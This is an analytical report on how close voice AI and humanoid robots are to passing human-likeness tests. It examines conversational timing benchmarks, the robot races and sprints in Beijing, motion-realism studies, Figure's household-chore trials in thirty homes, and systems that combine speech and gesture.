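People reply to one another within a fraction of a second. Li and colleagues left 180 to 230 milliseconds between turns when they synthesised dialogues to sound human. People could hardly reply that fast if they waited for silence before starting to think, so they must often work out what to say while the other person is still talking. A chain of programs cannot do this, because the language model receives nothing until the turn is over.

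But responding faster is not always better. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested conversational systems on 237 clips from real video calls. Depending on the clip, the right behaviour was to stay silent, keep talking, give way, take over smoothly, or make a brief acknowledgement. The timing score is the share of clips in which a system behaved correctly.

According to NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* page, real people scored 90%, with a median delay of 1.4 seconds. That is far longer than a fifth of a second, presumably because the clips include pauses for thought and other moments when a polite listener waits. Systems that chained a speech model to an animated face were 2.8 to 3.5 seconds slower than people, a lag that a judge would notice in less than ten minutes.

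If a judge interrupts with "no, the other one", a person usually stops within a word or two. A turn-based system might keep talking until it finishes its paragraph, or it might stop because somebody coughed. A good conversational partner also has to distinguish an interruption from a murmur of agreement or a remark to someone else in the room.

Brief acknowledgements such as "mhmm" show that a listener is following without taking a turn to speak. Without them, someone telling a long story over the phone will probably stop to ask whether the other person is still there. A chained system cannot make these sounds at the right moment because it has to wait for the speaker to finish before it responds. Jones and Bergen avoided all these problems in their typed test, where the software delayed each message based on the lengths of that message and the one before it.

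### The systems of late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026. DeepLearning.AI's *One model talks another one thinks* reports that in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, raters preferred GPT-Live to OpenAI's previous voice mode 75.7% of the time. The conversations were about as long as Q1 requires. But OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own older system, so the result doesn't show how human-like GPT-Live is.

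In September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that GPT‑Live‑1 scored 30 percentage points higher than another OpenAI model on Full Duplex Bench, which tests pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and acknowledgements. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT‑Live‑1 cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with turn-based systems, giving learners more time to think.

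On 9 November the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, an on-screen character with the face and voice of a real actress. Emma runs on a full-duplex model called Nuplex, which produces both the face and the speech. Skinner (2026) reports in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* that Emma soon became an internet sensation. This popularity is poor evidence about Q1, since people who share a clip of Emma know that she is an AI.

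Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) tested several systems on 1,785 questions from the company's own recordings of real conversations, comparing when each system began its reply with when the person in the recording had begun theirs. Nuplex's timing overlapped the human timing by 89%, and the next closest system's by 35%. Moshi and PersonaPlex answered faster than Nuplex, while GPT-Live and Google's Gemini Live took longer.

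There are a few reasons to discount this. The measured delays for GPT-Live and Gemini Live include the time audio spent travelling over the internet. Nuance Labs also used its own recordings, and a model trained on similar conversations would have an advantage with them. More importantly, the figure seems to compare the spread of reply times rather than individual replies. A system that drew its delays at random from the human spread would overlap almost perfectly, yet it might hesitate for a second before saying "yes" and then answer a hard question instantly.

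Even if the 89% is accurate, it does not overturn the February result, because Li and colleagues largely removed timing from their test by evening out the pauses and dropping the interruptions. A system could go from clumsy to perfect turn-taking and score the same. The machines lost because of flat intonation, weak emotion and a servile manner.

There is some reason to expect progress on those too. OpenAI's raters considered how natural conversations felt as well as their timing, and developers can now adjust GPT-Live's tone, pace and style with written instructions. Nuance Labs worked with the actress to capture how she listens and reacts, and designed Emma to disagree with people. The best voice system of December 2026 would probably beat 31% comfortably if someone repeated the February test. But preference scores and reply times don't measure how often a judge would take a system for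 a person, and winning half of all games against a live human would still be a big jump.

Another, more mundane obstacle for Q1 is that companies don't want their products to pass. Emma never claims to be human, and Nuance Labs refuses developers' instructions to make it do so. OpenAI watermarks GPT-Live's audio, and a public tool can detect the watermark, so the organisers would have to keep the judges from using that tool. Researchers may therefore use an open model such as PersonaPlex, which lets them set any role with a text prompt, even if a commercial system would do better.

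Cost, at least, should not be an obstacle. OpenAI charges developers five cents a minute for GPT-Live's voice, so 300 ten-minute conversations would cost $150, plus any charges for the larger model in the background.

The judges will change as well. OpenAI reported in July that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. If familiarity helps people recognise machine voices, as it seemed to in the February test, judges in 2029 will be harder to fool than those in 2025, and forecasts based only on how fast the machines improve will be a little too optimistic.

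### Memory over long conversations

Memory should be a minor problem in a ten-minute test. Li and colleagues found that voice systems were already close to people at keeping track of a short dialogue. Typed chats also contain little text, with a median of 22 messages in the fifteen-minute games. At that pace, a two-hour interview would come to fewer than 53,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 words, which a current language model can process all at once.

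A model can draw on only a limited amount of earlier conversation, known as its context. Recorded speech takes up more of that space than a transcript, so a long call may exceed the limit. According to Uberti and Malkani, GPT-Live handles this by loading a shortened version of the context into a second copy of the model while the first keeps talking. The two run side by side until the second has caught up, and then the system switches to it without a gap in the sound.

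This keeps the call going, but a shorter record is likely to lose some detail. A judge could test for this by mentioning a sister's name early on and asking for it an hour later. Forgetting it would be weak evidence of a machine, since people forget names too, and perfect recall of every sentence would look just as suspicious. OpenAI says the September version of GPT-Live retains context better in long sessions, but does not say by how much.

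Short tests can also miss faults that appear only with time. Before the launch, OpenAI ran GPT-Live silently alongside real ChatGPT calls and found engineering faults rather than conversational slips. These had rarely shown up in short trials because they depended on how long a session had lasted and what had built up during it.

The machine also has to remember what it has said about itself. A machine playing a 19-year-old has to invent details that a person could usually recall, such as a school or a quarrel with a flatmate, and keep them consistent however often the judge returns to them. In Harnad's lifelong version of the test, the character would also have to grow older.

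## How human-like robot movement is now

Robots are now much better at moving their bodies than at using their hands. In 2026 humanoids outran the best human athletes over several distances. But when the company Figure sent its humanoids into thirty unfamiliar homes, they finished only a little over half of their chores. Q2 depends on chores, so race results should barely change a forecast for it.

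### Learning to move in simulation

A robot on two legs has to correct its balance many times a second, and engineers used to write the rules for this by hand. Many now train a neural network in a simulator instead. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, one such network replaced 109,504 lines of the company's code. The training works roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect recordings of people moving and adjust them to fit the robot's limbs and joints.
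2. In the simulator, the network reads the positions of the joints and the motion of the body, and sends a command to every motor.
3. The simulator works out how the body moves as a result, and a formula awards points for staying close to the recording.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the network so that commands that earned many points become more likely, and the simulated robot tries again.

Engineers call this kind of trial and error "reinforcement learning". At first the simulated robot falls over almost at once, but this damages no hardware. Figure used more than 1,000 hours of human movement data and had over 200,000 simulated robots practising in parallel. If each robot moved at real-life speed, one hour of training would add up to nearly 23 years of practice.

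No simulator is exact, however. If the simulated floor grips a little better than a real one, the network may learn a stride that depends on the extra grip, and the real robot will slip. To prevent this, engineers vary the physics from one simulated robot to the next, changing the friction of the floor, the mass of the limbs, and the delay between a command and the movement. A network that copes with all of these variations can't depend on any particular value, so it has a better chance of coping with the real robot too. This technique is called domain randomisation, and Figure credits it with letting the network run directly on real robots.

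The human recordings influence the style of the movement too. A network rewarded only for going forward and staying upright may learn an ugly shuffle. Because the network copied people, Figure also didn't have to write separate scoring formulas for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

This method suits legs better than hands. Simulators model rigid limbs pushing against a floor well, but a towel can crumple in countless ways, and whether a plate slips through a robot's fingers depends on details that are hard to model. So companies train robot hands mostly on recordings of real people and robots, which take much longer to collect than simulated data.

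### The Beijing half-marathons

The clearest measure of progress in whole-body movement is a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing. Twenty teams entered the first one in April 2025. The city's report, *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025), gives the winning time as 2:40:42. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, fell once and needed three battery changes, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025). Only six robots finished, and the head of one of the others came off in a fall.

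More than 100 teams entered the robot half marathon in April 2026. Lightning, a robot from the phone maker Honor, won in 50:26, faster than the human record of 57:20. It averaged about 25 km/h, compared with about 8 km/h for the 2025 winner.

Lightning was among the roughly 40% of robots that navigated the course autonomously, while people steered the rest by remote control. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) reports that the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026) reports that another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, crossed the line first in 48:19. The multiplier raised its time to about 57:59, which put it behind Lightning and two more autonomous Honor robots that took about 51 and 53 minutes.

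"Autonomous" here means only that the robots had to follow the course, which had slopes, bends and narrow stretches. They started thirty seconds apart, and a judge in a golf cart accompanied each one. Even so, one robot fell at the start and another bumped into a barrier.

The threefold improvement in one year is a poor basis for extrapolation. With five times as many teams, the best robot was likely to be better even if the typical robot had hardly improved. Honor also built its robot for running, with features that would not help it do other tasks, such as making a bed. An engineer from the company said in PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026) that the robot had legs about 95 cm long, modelled on those of outstanding athletes, and a powerful liquid-cooling system.

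### The sprints of August 2026

In August 2026 a humanoid robot beat Usain Bolt's record for 100 metres. It ran 9.39 seconds on 22 August, at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Robots of the same model, a newer Tiangong Ultra, ran 8.86 seconds three days later and 8.64 seconds in the final on 26 August. Some early reports gave the time in the final as 8.84 seconds, but Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) carries a correction.

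The times in the table come from the Beijing authorities, the broadcaster SBS, Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) and Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026).

| Distance | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | over 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
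| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 |

Several reports add a high jump of 2.88 metres, against a human record of 2.45. The robot jumped from a standstill, whereas the human record comes from a running jump, so the two are different events. (A running jump lets an athlete turn some forward speed into height, so the comparison flatters the human if anything.)

A two-legged robot has now outrun people, and surveys of AI researchers have included a robot runner among their milestones. But the sprinters were odd humanoids. Scott Walter, who assesses robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that their builders had left out the hands and wrists and removed joints from the shoulders, hips and ankles to save weight. Honor had lengthened its robot's legs by 10 cm. The sprinters also couldn't brake, and several of them, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after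 the finish. Sparks flew, and staff sprayed the machines on the ground with fire extinguishers. Helpers carried nearly all of them away on stretchers.

Walter thinks that locomotion is "mostly solved". That seems fair for running fast on a prepared track, but premature for turning around between a bed and a wardrobe with full arms. Human sprinters can also handle everyday tasks off the track. Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress would be humanoids working autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories.

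The Games also included housework, hotel service and emergency response. Only a little over 40% of the events required full autonomy, so a good result in one of these events isn't evidence about Q2 unless its rules excluded remote control. Popa notes that people controlled much of what the robots did in 2025, so that share was still an improvement.

### Which movements give a robot away

Speed has little to do with looking human. In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how human-like robots' movements are. They collected video of 11 humanoid robot models, mostly from robot shows and competitions in China, and of people doing the same 15 kinds of action. Software then converted every performer into the same plain, computer-drawn body, so that nobody could recognize a robot by its metal shell.

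The dataset contained 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of robots. Ten volunteers performed most of the human clips, and the rest came from YouTube. Nearly half of the robot clips came from simulations. Thirty raters scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person), which took each of them almost 17 hours. The researchers dropped five raters whose scores were inconsistent with the others'.

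The table shows the average scores for people and real robots on the five actions with the largest gaps between them and the five with the smallest. It leaves out simulated robots.

| Action | People | Robots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 3.23 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.53 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | 2.24 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.14 |
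| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Sitting | 4.18 | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Skiing | 3.13 | 1.76 | 1.37 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 1.21 |

Robots were easiest to tell from people when they moved fast or responded to something, such as a ball. Their smooth or repetitive movements looked more human, but even in walking they scored more than a point below people. Running was among the least human-like actions, although robots were about to run faster than any person.

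The clips of people also scored well below 5. The plain figure probably lost some of what makes human movement look human, and raters who know that half of the clips show robots will be suspicious of all of them. The researchers tracked the robots with a program designed for human bodies because it worked better than programs made for robots, but it could easily have distorted the robots' movement by smoothing out some jerks or adding others.

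Another limitation is that the raters gave scores and did not have to say whether they were watching a person or a robot. The researchers define a pass as observers being unable to tell the difference, and average scores don't show how often observers would answer correctly. The gaps in scores are large enough, though, that observers would surely beat chance on most of these actions.

The results are already becoming outdated, since much of the footage dates from 2025. Li, Liu and colleagues also tested a robot from outside their collection, IRON, which the Chinese carmaker XPeng released in November 2025. It scored 4.36, higher than the average for people walking. A few seconds of footage of one company's robot can't overturn the other results, but it suggests that the best robots moved much more like people than the typical robot did.

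Some volunteers imitated robots, and their scores overlapped with those of real robots. In some pairs of dance clips, the person and the robot scored almost the same. So a low score doesn't prove that a robot made the movement, and Q3 needs human operators who are trying to behave normally.

*Towards Motion Turing Test* also covers whether AI could replace the raters. Scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the raters' scores poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.23. A small program the researchers trained on the ratings reached 0.68, but whoever runs Q3 will still need people to watch the robot.

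A program can instead aim to catch robots that people might miss. *I-Robot*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, was motivated by the worry that a humanoid in ordinary clothes could pass for a person in security footage and give somebody a false alibi. The researchers gathered movements from people and 38 kinds of humanoid doing the same 11 actions. Their program uses the sequence of poses and the change from each pose to the next, which should make it sensitive to jerks and hesitations. It classified the movements better than standard programs did.

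The paper's premise that commercial humanoids now closely match human movement conflicts with the low scores in the Motion Turing Test. A robot is much easier to mistake for a person when it walks past in blurred security footage than when a viewer looks carefully at it jumping. The program outperforms others, but that doesn't show how often it is right.

The gap matters less for Q3 than it may seem, because both kinds of session use the same body, so stiff knees won't reveal the program. Observers will have to look for other signs, such as a long pause before an unfamiliar cupboard or a hand that misses a cup the same way three times.

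### From camera images to hand movements

Most of the recent progress with robot hands comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers usually start with a model trained on huge numbers of pictures and texts, because it can already recognize a pillow and identify the sink as the place for dirty plates. They then train it on recordings of robots at work so that it produces movements as well as words.

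Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes one of these models at work in homes that were not in its training data. Suppose someone tells the robot to clean the bedroom:

1. The model looks at the camera images and writes down the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow".
2. A smaller part of the network takes that step and the images, and produces one second of movement as a sequence of 50 commands for the joints. It begins with random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion.
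3. The robot carries out the movement, and the model looks again.

Since the model keeps looking, it can recover if the pillow slips or somebody moves it.

Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Physical Intelligence had only about 400 hours of recordings from the type of mobile robot it was testing, so it added recordings from other robots, pictures and text from the web, and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a job. The company then left out one source at a time. The robot succeeded in putting unfamiliar objects in a drawer 94% of the time with all the data, 74% without the web data, and 31% without the recordings of stationary robots in many other homes. Learning what objects are called from the web helped, but experience of many different rooms seems to have helped more.

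Once the training data covered about 100 places, the model did nearly as well in a new place as a version trained there. This is encouraging for Q2, since nobody can collect data in every customer's kitchen. However, the success rates are averages over parts of a job, such as the share of objects put in the right place. A robot that puts away nine plates out of ten scores 90% on that measure but zero on Q2. Physical Intelligence's robots also moved on wheels, which Q2 allows, so they avoided the problem of balance.

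Figure took on balance as well. If a humanoid lifts a heavy pan, its balance changes, and if it steps forward, so does what it can reach. Engineers used to separate the two, so that a robot would walk, stop, steady itself, reach, and then walk again. Helix 02, which Figure released in January 2026, controls the whole body at once with three networks running at different speeds:

- The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets the next goal.
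- The second turns that goal and the readings from the robot's sensors into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second.
- The fastest is the balance network trained in simulation, which adjusts the motors 1,000 times a second to reach those targets without falling.

*US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a robot took four minutes to unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away, and reload and start the machine. It performed 61 separate actions with no human help. At one point it shut a drawer with its hip because its hands were full.

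The film is impressive, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure didn't disclose an error rate or how many attempts the film took. Helix 02 had also learned from data collected in the places where it would work. The demonstration shows that a humanoid can do the whole job in a familiar kitchen, but not how often it would succeed there or how it would perform in an unfamiliar one.

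### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure's next model, Helix 2.5, produced the most useful evidence so far for Q2. Adcock (2026), Figure's founder and chief executive, announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without any new training. The robots had three chores: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed.

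Figure counted a trial as a failure if the robot left even one toy out or if a person had to step in for safety. It also set time limits, such as one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. People scattered the toys and crumpled the towels again before every trial, and Figure checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the chores.

Figure also ran the same trials with a second version of the model. Both versions learned the three chores from the same recordings, but only one first trained on Index, its large collection of data on how people behave. In *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean programmers' forum, Park (2026) copies the counts from Figure's chart.

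| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives the overall rate without Index as 9%, but the counts come to 8.3%.)

Because only the Index training differed, the comparison is strong evidence that a robot can learn something useful from data about people, which is much easier to collect than data from robots.

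The jump is so large partly because Figure counted a run as a success only if the robot cleared every toy. If there are 14 toys and success on each is independent, a robot that clears them all 5% of the time gets each toy right about 81% of the time, and one that clears them all 40% of the time gets each right about 94% of the time. An eightfold rise in finished jobs therefore needed only about a threefold drop in mistakes. To clear all the toys 90% of the time, the robot would have to get each one right about 99.2% of the time, so mistakes would have to fall by another factor of eight. For towels, they would have to fall by a factor of about four. Successes aren't really independent, since one awkward sofa could cause several mistakes, but these estimates give a fair idea of how much improvement is needed.

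Helix 2.5 is further from Q2 than the gap between 56% and 90% suggests. Figure chose the three chores itself and trained a separate version of the model for each, using recordings made elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new. An organiser would draw Q2's jobs at random, and a robot that has learned only three would fail most of them. The homes may also have been easier than average. GeekPark, a Chinese technology site, remarks in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that they still look like thirty well-lit show flats.

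Two people in the industry quickly criticised the result. One of them, Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, said that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, and pointed to the 183 failures. Sunday had reported that its own robot folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. GeekPark notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. Zhao's point still holds, because few people would let a robot handle their glassware unsupervised if it failed nearly half the time.

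Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoids, went further and took the numbers as proof that robots can't generalise by imitating people. In his view, a system that generalises works in a new place every time, but people don't meet that standard either. A robot that makes 67% of the beds in homes it has never seen has clearly carried something over from its training, and the version without Index carried over much less.

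It is harder to say whether more data will close the gap. Figure trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the models got better at predicting the robot's next movement with every doubling. Extrapolating from the first three results gave the fourth almost exactly. Figure calls this a scaling law, by analogy with the steady gains that language models made from more data and computing power. But the robot's success at chores could plateau even as these predictions keep improving, if the remaining failures come from rare situations that the data hardly covers. We would learn much more from repeating the 30-home test with a later model.

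### Touch and falling

In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that companies such as Figure and Tesla would not give robots skilled hands by training them on videos of people, because the videos don't record what the fingers feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people whose fingertips have been numbed struggle to strike a match even though they can see normally.

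Brooks also answered the usual objection, that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images once they had enough data. He argued that engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture sound and pictures in a form that kept the important information. They have no comparable experience with touch, so a company that collects millions of hours of video may be collecting the wrong data.

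Later results support part of this argument and count against another. Helix 2.5 learned a good deal from data on human behaviour, and Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that an earlier model learned to navigate cluttered homes from video of people alone, with no robot demonstrations. So the strong claim, that robots will get little practical use from watching people, looks wrong. But walking across a room requires hardly any touch, and toys and bedding can be handled with a clumsy grip.

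Brooks's objection should matter most for fine work, and Figure seems to have partly accepted it. Its newer robots have a camera in each palm and touch sensors in the fingertips that detect a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. With these, Helix 02 has unscrewed a bottle cap, picked a single pill out of a box, pushed exactly 5 ml out of a syringe and taken small metal parts from a jumbled pile. Figure says these jobs were not possible without the new sensors.

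Figure presents the four tasks in videos, without success rates, so the videos show only that a robot with a sense of touch can sometimes do delicate work. A few fingertip sensors also detect much less than a human hand, which feels slipping and stretching all over its skin. Walter, who was positive about legs, told Live Science that "a dexterous and robust hand is still elusive".

If Brooks is right, robots should keep improving at handling toys and towels but stall on jobs that people do largely by feel, such as doing up buttons or finding a key at the bottom of a bag. Q2 can avoid much of this difficulty, because loading a dishwasher and making a bed depend mostly on sight. A company could plausibly reach 90% on a list of such jobs with hands that Brooks would consider poor, but probably not if the list included sewing on a button.

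The other half of the essay is about falling. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and expected that two-legged robots would need to become much safer before regulators let them work among people. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and its weight falls twice as far, so it hits the ground with about sixteen times the energy. The 2025 half-marathon winner stood about 1.8 metres tall and weighed around 55 kg. If it toppled over, it would release about 500 joules, as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from five metres, which could seriously injure a toddler.

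The races in Beijing haven't done much to answer this, since robots fell in both half-marathons and the sprinters couldn't stop. But running flat out is a much harder test of balance than walking round a bed. In Figure's 30 homes, a safety intervention counted as a failure, so a robot that nearly fell on somebody would score zero, the same as one that left a towel on the floor. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the 183 failures involved safety interventions.

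A wheeled robot with a heavy base is much less likely to topple than a legged one, which is one reason to expect that the first machine to pass Q2 or Q3 will have wheels. Stairs would be a problem for it unless the organisers choose homes or jobs without them.

### Robots at work and at home

Sales of these robots are growing, but from a low base. The research firm Omdia, quoted by the Associated Press, found that the Chinese companies AGIBOT and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 general-purpose robots in 2025, and UBTech shipped more than 1,000. The robot maker Figure says it has built over 350 of its current model and can now finish one every hour.

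Shipments are poor evidence of ability. A university may buy a humanoid to develop its own software on, and a shopping centre may hire one to dance at the entrance. Both robots count as shipments, but neither has to be able to do a day's work. Better evidence for Q2 would be robots that customers keep paying for because they get the work done.

There are a few such cases in factories. Sacra's *Figure AI* describes a trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure's previous model loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. The robot ran for about 1,250 hours in total, loading roughly 72 parts an hour. Sacra mentions daily ten-hour shifts, but 1,250 hours would fill only 125 of them, about half the weekdays in 11 months. The robot did the same job in the same place, with parts that arrived in the same way. This is real work and good evidence of durability, but a factory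 can arrange everything to suit the robot in a way that a family won't.

Home robots are at an earlier stage, and people still control them for some tasks. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, NEO. The company said NEO would do some things by itself, and an employee could operate it remotely for chores it hadn't learned, at a time the owner had agreed to. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO shortly before the launch, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it for every chore.

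Using remote operators is a reasonable way to start a business. The customer gets the dishes done, and the company gets recordings from real kitchens, which it needs to train its models. The owner has to accept a stranger looking round the house through the robot's cameras. But remote operation makes sales and customer satisfaction very hard to interpret, because a household could be delighted with a robot that is mostly controlled by a person in an office. Before counting such a robot towards Q2, a forecaster would need to know what share of whole chores it finishes without any help from an operator, even for ten seconds.

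## Whether existing parts can be joined

Engineers have already built robots that talk while they work, so the parts can be joined, at least in a weak sense. *VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that answered questions while it went on picking things up. But Q3 requires conversation during ordinary housework in strangers' homes, and nobody seems to have shown that yet. People who say that only integration remains think of it as routine engineering. The evidence supports them on whether the parts can be joined, but much less on how well the combined system works.

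### A question while the robot carries a cup

Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup of tea to the living room when somebody behind it calls out, "Did you put sugar in that?" A person would answer over their shoulder and keep walking. The robot has to do roughly the following:

1. **Hear.** It separates the voice from the noise of the kettle and its own motors, and works out that the question is meant for it and is finished.
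2. **Decide.** A question needs an answer, but "stop!" or "take it upstairs instead" needs a change of movement.
3. **Answer.** It has to know what its hands did at the counter a minute ago, and say so.
4. **Gesture.** It might turn its head or lift its free hand, but not the hand with the tea.
5. **Balance.** It keeps itself upright and the cup level throughout.
6. **Finish.** It still has to take the tea to the right person and put it down.

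These steps run at very different speeds. The table gives times for three research systems: VITA-E, the ELLSA model from *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (2025), and a gesturing robot from *SocialHumanoid* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

| Step | System | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Take in speech and decide how to react | ELLSA | blocks of 1 second |
| Begin a spoken answer | VITA-E | 2.26 seconds on average |
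| Fit about 4 seconds of gesture to the robot's body | SocialHumanoid | 1.25 seconds |
| Update the movement of the whole body | SocialHumanoid | every 0.02 seconds |
| Send commands to the joints | SocialHumanoid | every 0.002 seconds |

A controller as fast as SocialHumanoid's would send more than 1,100 commands to the joints during one of VITA-E's answers, so it can't wait for the language model before each command. Engineers therefore split the work, as Figure did in Helix 02. A slow part sets a goal, such as "carry the cup to the table", and a fast part moves the joints to achieve it.

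Separate systems for talking and moving can work together because most information never has to pass between them. The difficulty is in the few cases where it must pass quickly. A warning like "Careful, the dog's behind you" has to get from the microphone to the legs in well under two seconds. Information also has to flow the other way, because a robot can't truthfully answer "have you got a good grip on it?" unless the system that talks has access to what the hand is doing.

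ELLSA works in one-second blocks, whereas some other systems decide every 0.16 seconds. Its developers suspect that the longer blocks made it easier for the model to learn when to speak. But longer blocks also delay reactions, so a robot walking at a metre per second could cover most of a metre before it began to process "stop!".

### How VITA-E talks and works at once

VITA-E runs two copies of the same model, so that one can carry out the current task while the other listens. Each output begins with a marker that tells the rest of the system what to do, such as speak, act, stop, or report that the job is finished.

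If a question arrives during a task, the listening copy answers it while the working copy continues. If the person says "stop", the listening copy halts the working one. If the person gives a new job, the listening copy halts the old job and takes over. Before starting the new job, the robot reverses its recent movements until it is back in its starting pose. That is a sensible precaution at a table, but people don't retrace their movements before starting a new job. Liu and colleagues plan to make the switch between jobs smoother.

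In tests on a Fourier GR2 humanoid, the system stopped talking when interrupted in all 30 trials, made all 30 emergency stops, and switched tasks correctly in 28 of 30 trials. In the two failures, the model treated the new order as conversation and replied without carrying it out.

Thirty trials without a failure are weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. A robot that ignored one "stop" in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time, and it would be unsafe around small children. The evidence for talking while working is weaker still. The researchers watched the robot and noticed no pauses or clumsiness, but they didn't count successes or ask outside observers. The jobs were also simple (picking up a can and putting a toy in a basket), and the robot learned each from 300 demonstrations. Human evaluators judged only 60% of the model's responses to finished tasks correct.

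The 2.26-second delay matters less for a forecast because it comes from a 2025 voice model. Full-duplex systems from late 2026 respond much faster, and someone will presumably put one in a robot.

### From speech to gesture

People move their hands, head and trunk as they talk, and a robot that stands rigid while it chats will look like a loudspeaker on legs. SocialHumanoid, which runs on a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, produces its gestures in four stages:

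1. A language model writes a reply to the user, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound.
2. A neural network takes the sound, an emotion label and the end of the previous movement. From these and some random noise it produces about four seconds of *human* movement.
3. Another program fits this movement to the robot, whose limbs have different proportions and whose joints have different limits. For every frame, it looks for joint angles that keep the robot's hands, elbows, feet and so on close to where the person's would be.
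4. A balance controller trained in simulation follows the result as closely as it can without falling over.

Nearly all the delay comes from fitting the movement to the robot, since the neural network takes only 0.006 seconds. The chain still produces gestures faster than the robot performs them. It generates about four seconds of gesture in 1.25 seconds, and the robot gestured without a break through a speech of more than ten minutes. But the system resumes listening only after it finishes its reply, so it doesn't react to interruptions.

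In *ECHO-G*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) removed the slow stage by converting recordings of people talking into robot movements before training, so that their network learned to produce the robot's joint angles directly. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, the network takes about 6 milliseconds per frame, and the robot needs a new frame only every 33 milliseconds.

ECHO-G generates gestures from both the sound and the words of the reply. In the researchers' examples, a version given only the sound kept the rhythm but made small gestures on important phrases. A version given only the words made more fitting gestures, but timed them less well.

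However, ECHO-G needs the complete recording and transcript of a reply before it can start. A full-duplex voice model composes its reply as it speaks and may stop mid-sentence if the listener objects. Joining these two parts, which are among the best available, would therefore require redesigning the gesture model to work from unfinished speech. ECHO-G's training data also included few examples of pointing, which is probably the most useful gesture in a kitchen. SocialHumanoid avoids this problem by using a library of 100 stored clips for pointing, greeting, counting and similar gestures.

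A third system adds body and face movements to an existing speech model without retraining it. Le Fil Robotique's *EMODY Flow* (2026), an article on a French robotics news site, reports that when the developers gave a network both rich sound and a plain emotion label, the network ignored the label and produced nearly the same movements for every emotion. They fixed this by adding a second network during training that had to recognise the emotion from the movement.

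EMODY Flow set records on BEAT2, a standard collection of recorded speakers, scoring 0.853 for moving in time with speech and 24.62 for variety. Real people score 0.703 and 11.97 on BEAT2 in Yang and colleagues' results. If the two teams measured in the same way, EMODY Flow keeps better time than people do and moves with about twice their variety, which might look exaggerated in ordinary conversation.

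### What viewers thought of the gestures

Viewers' ratings are a better measure than these formulas. Forty-five people gave ECHO-G an average of 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for the versions that had only sound or only words, and 1.80 for an older program that generates human movements, which the researchers converted for the robot. But the viewers watched computer renderings, so their ratings don't reflect what motors, gravity and a real floor do to the movement. The comparison also left out real human gestures, so we don't know how those would have scored on the same robot body.

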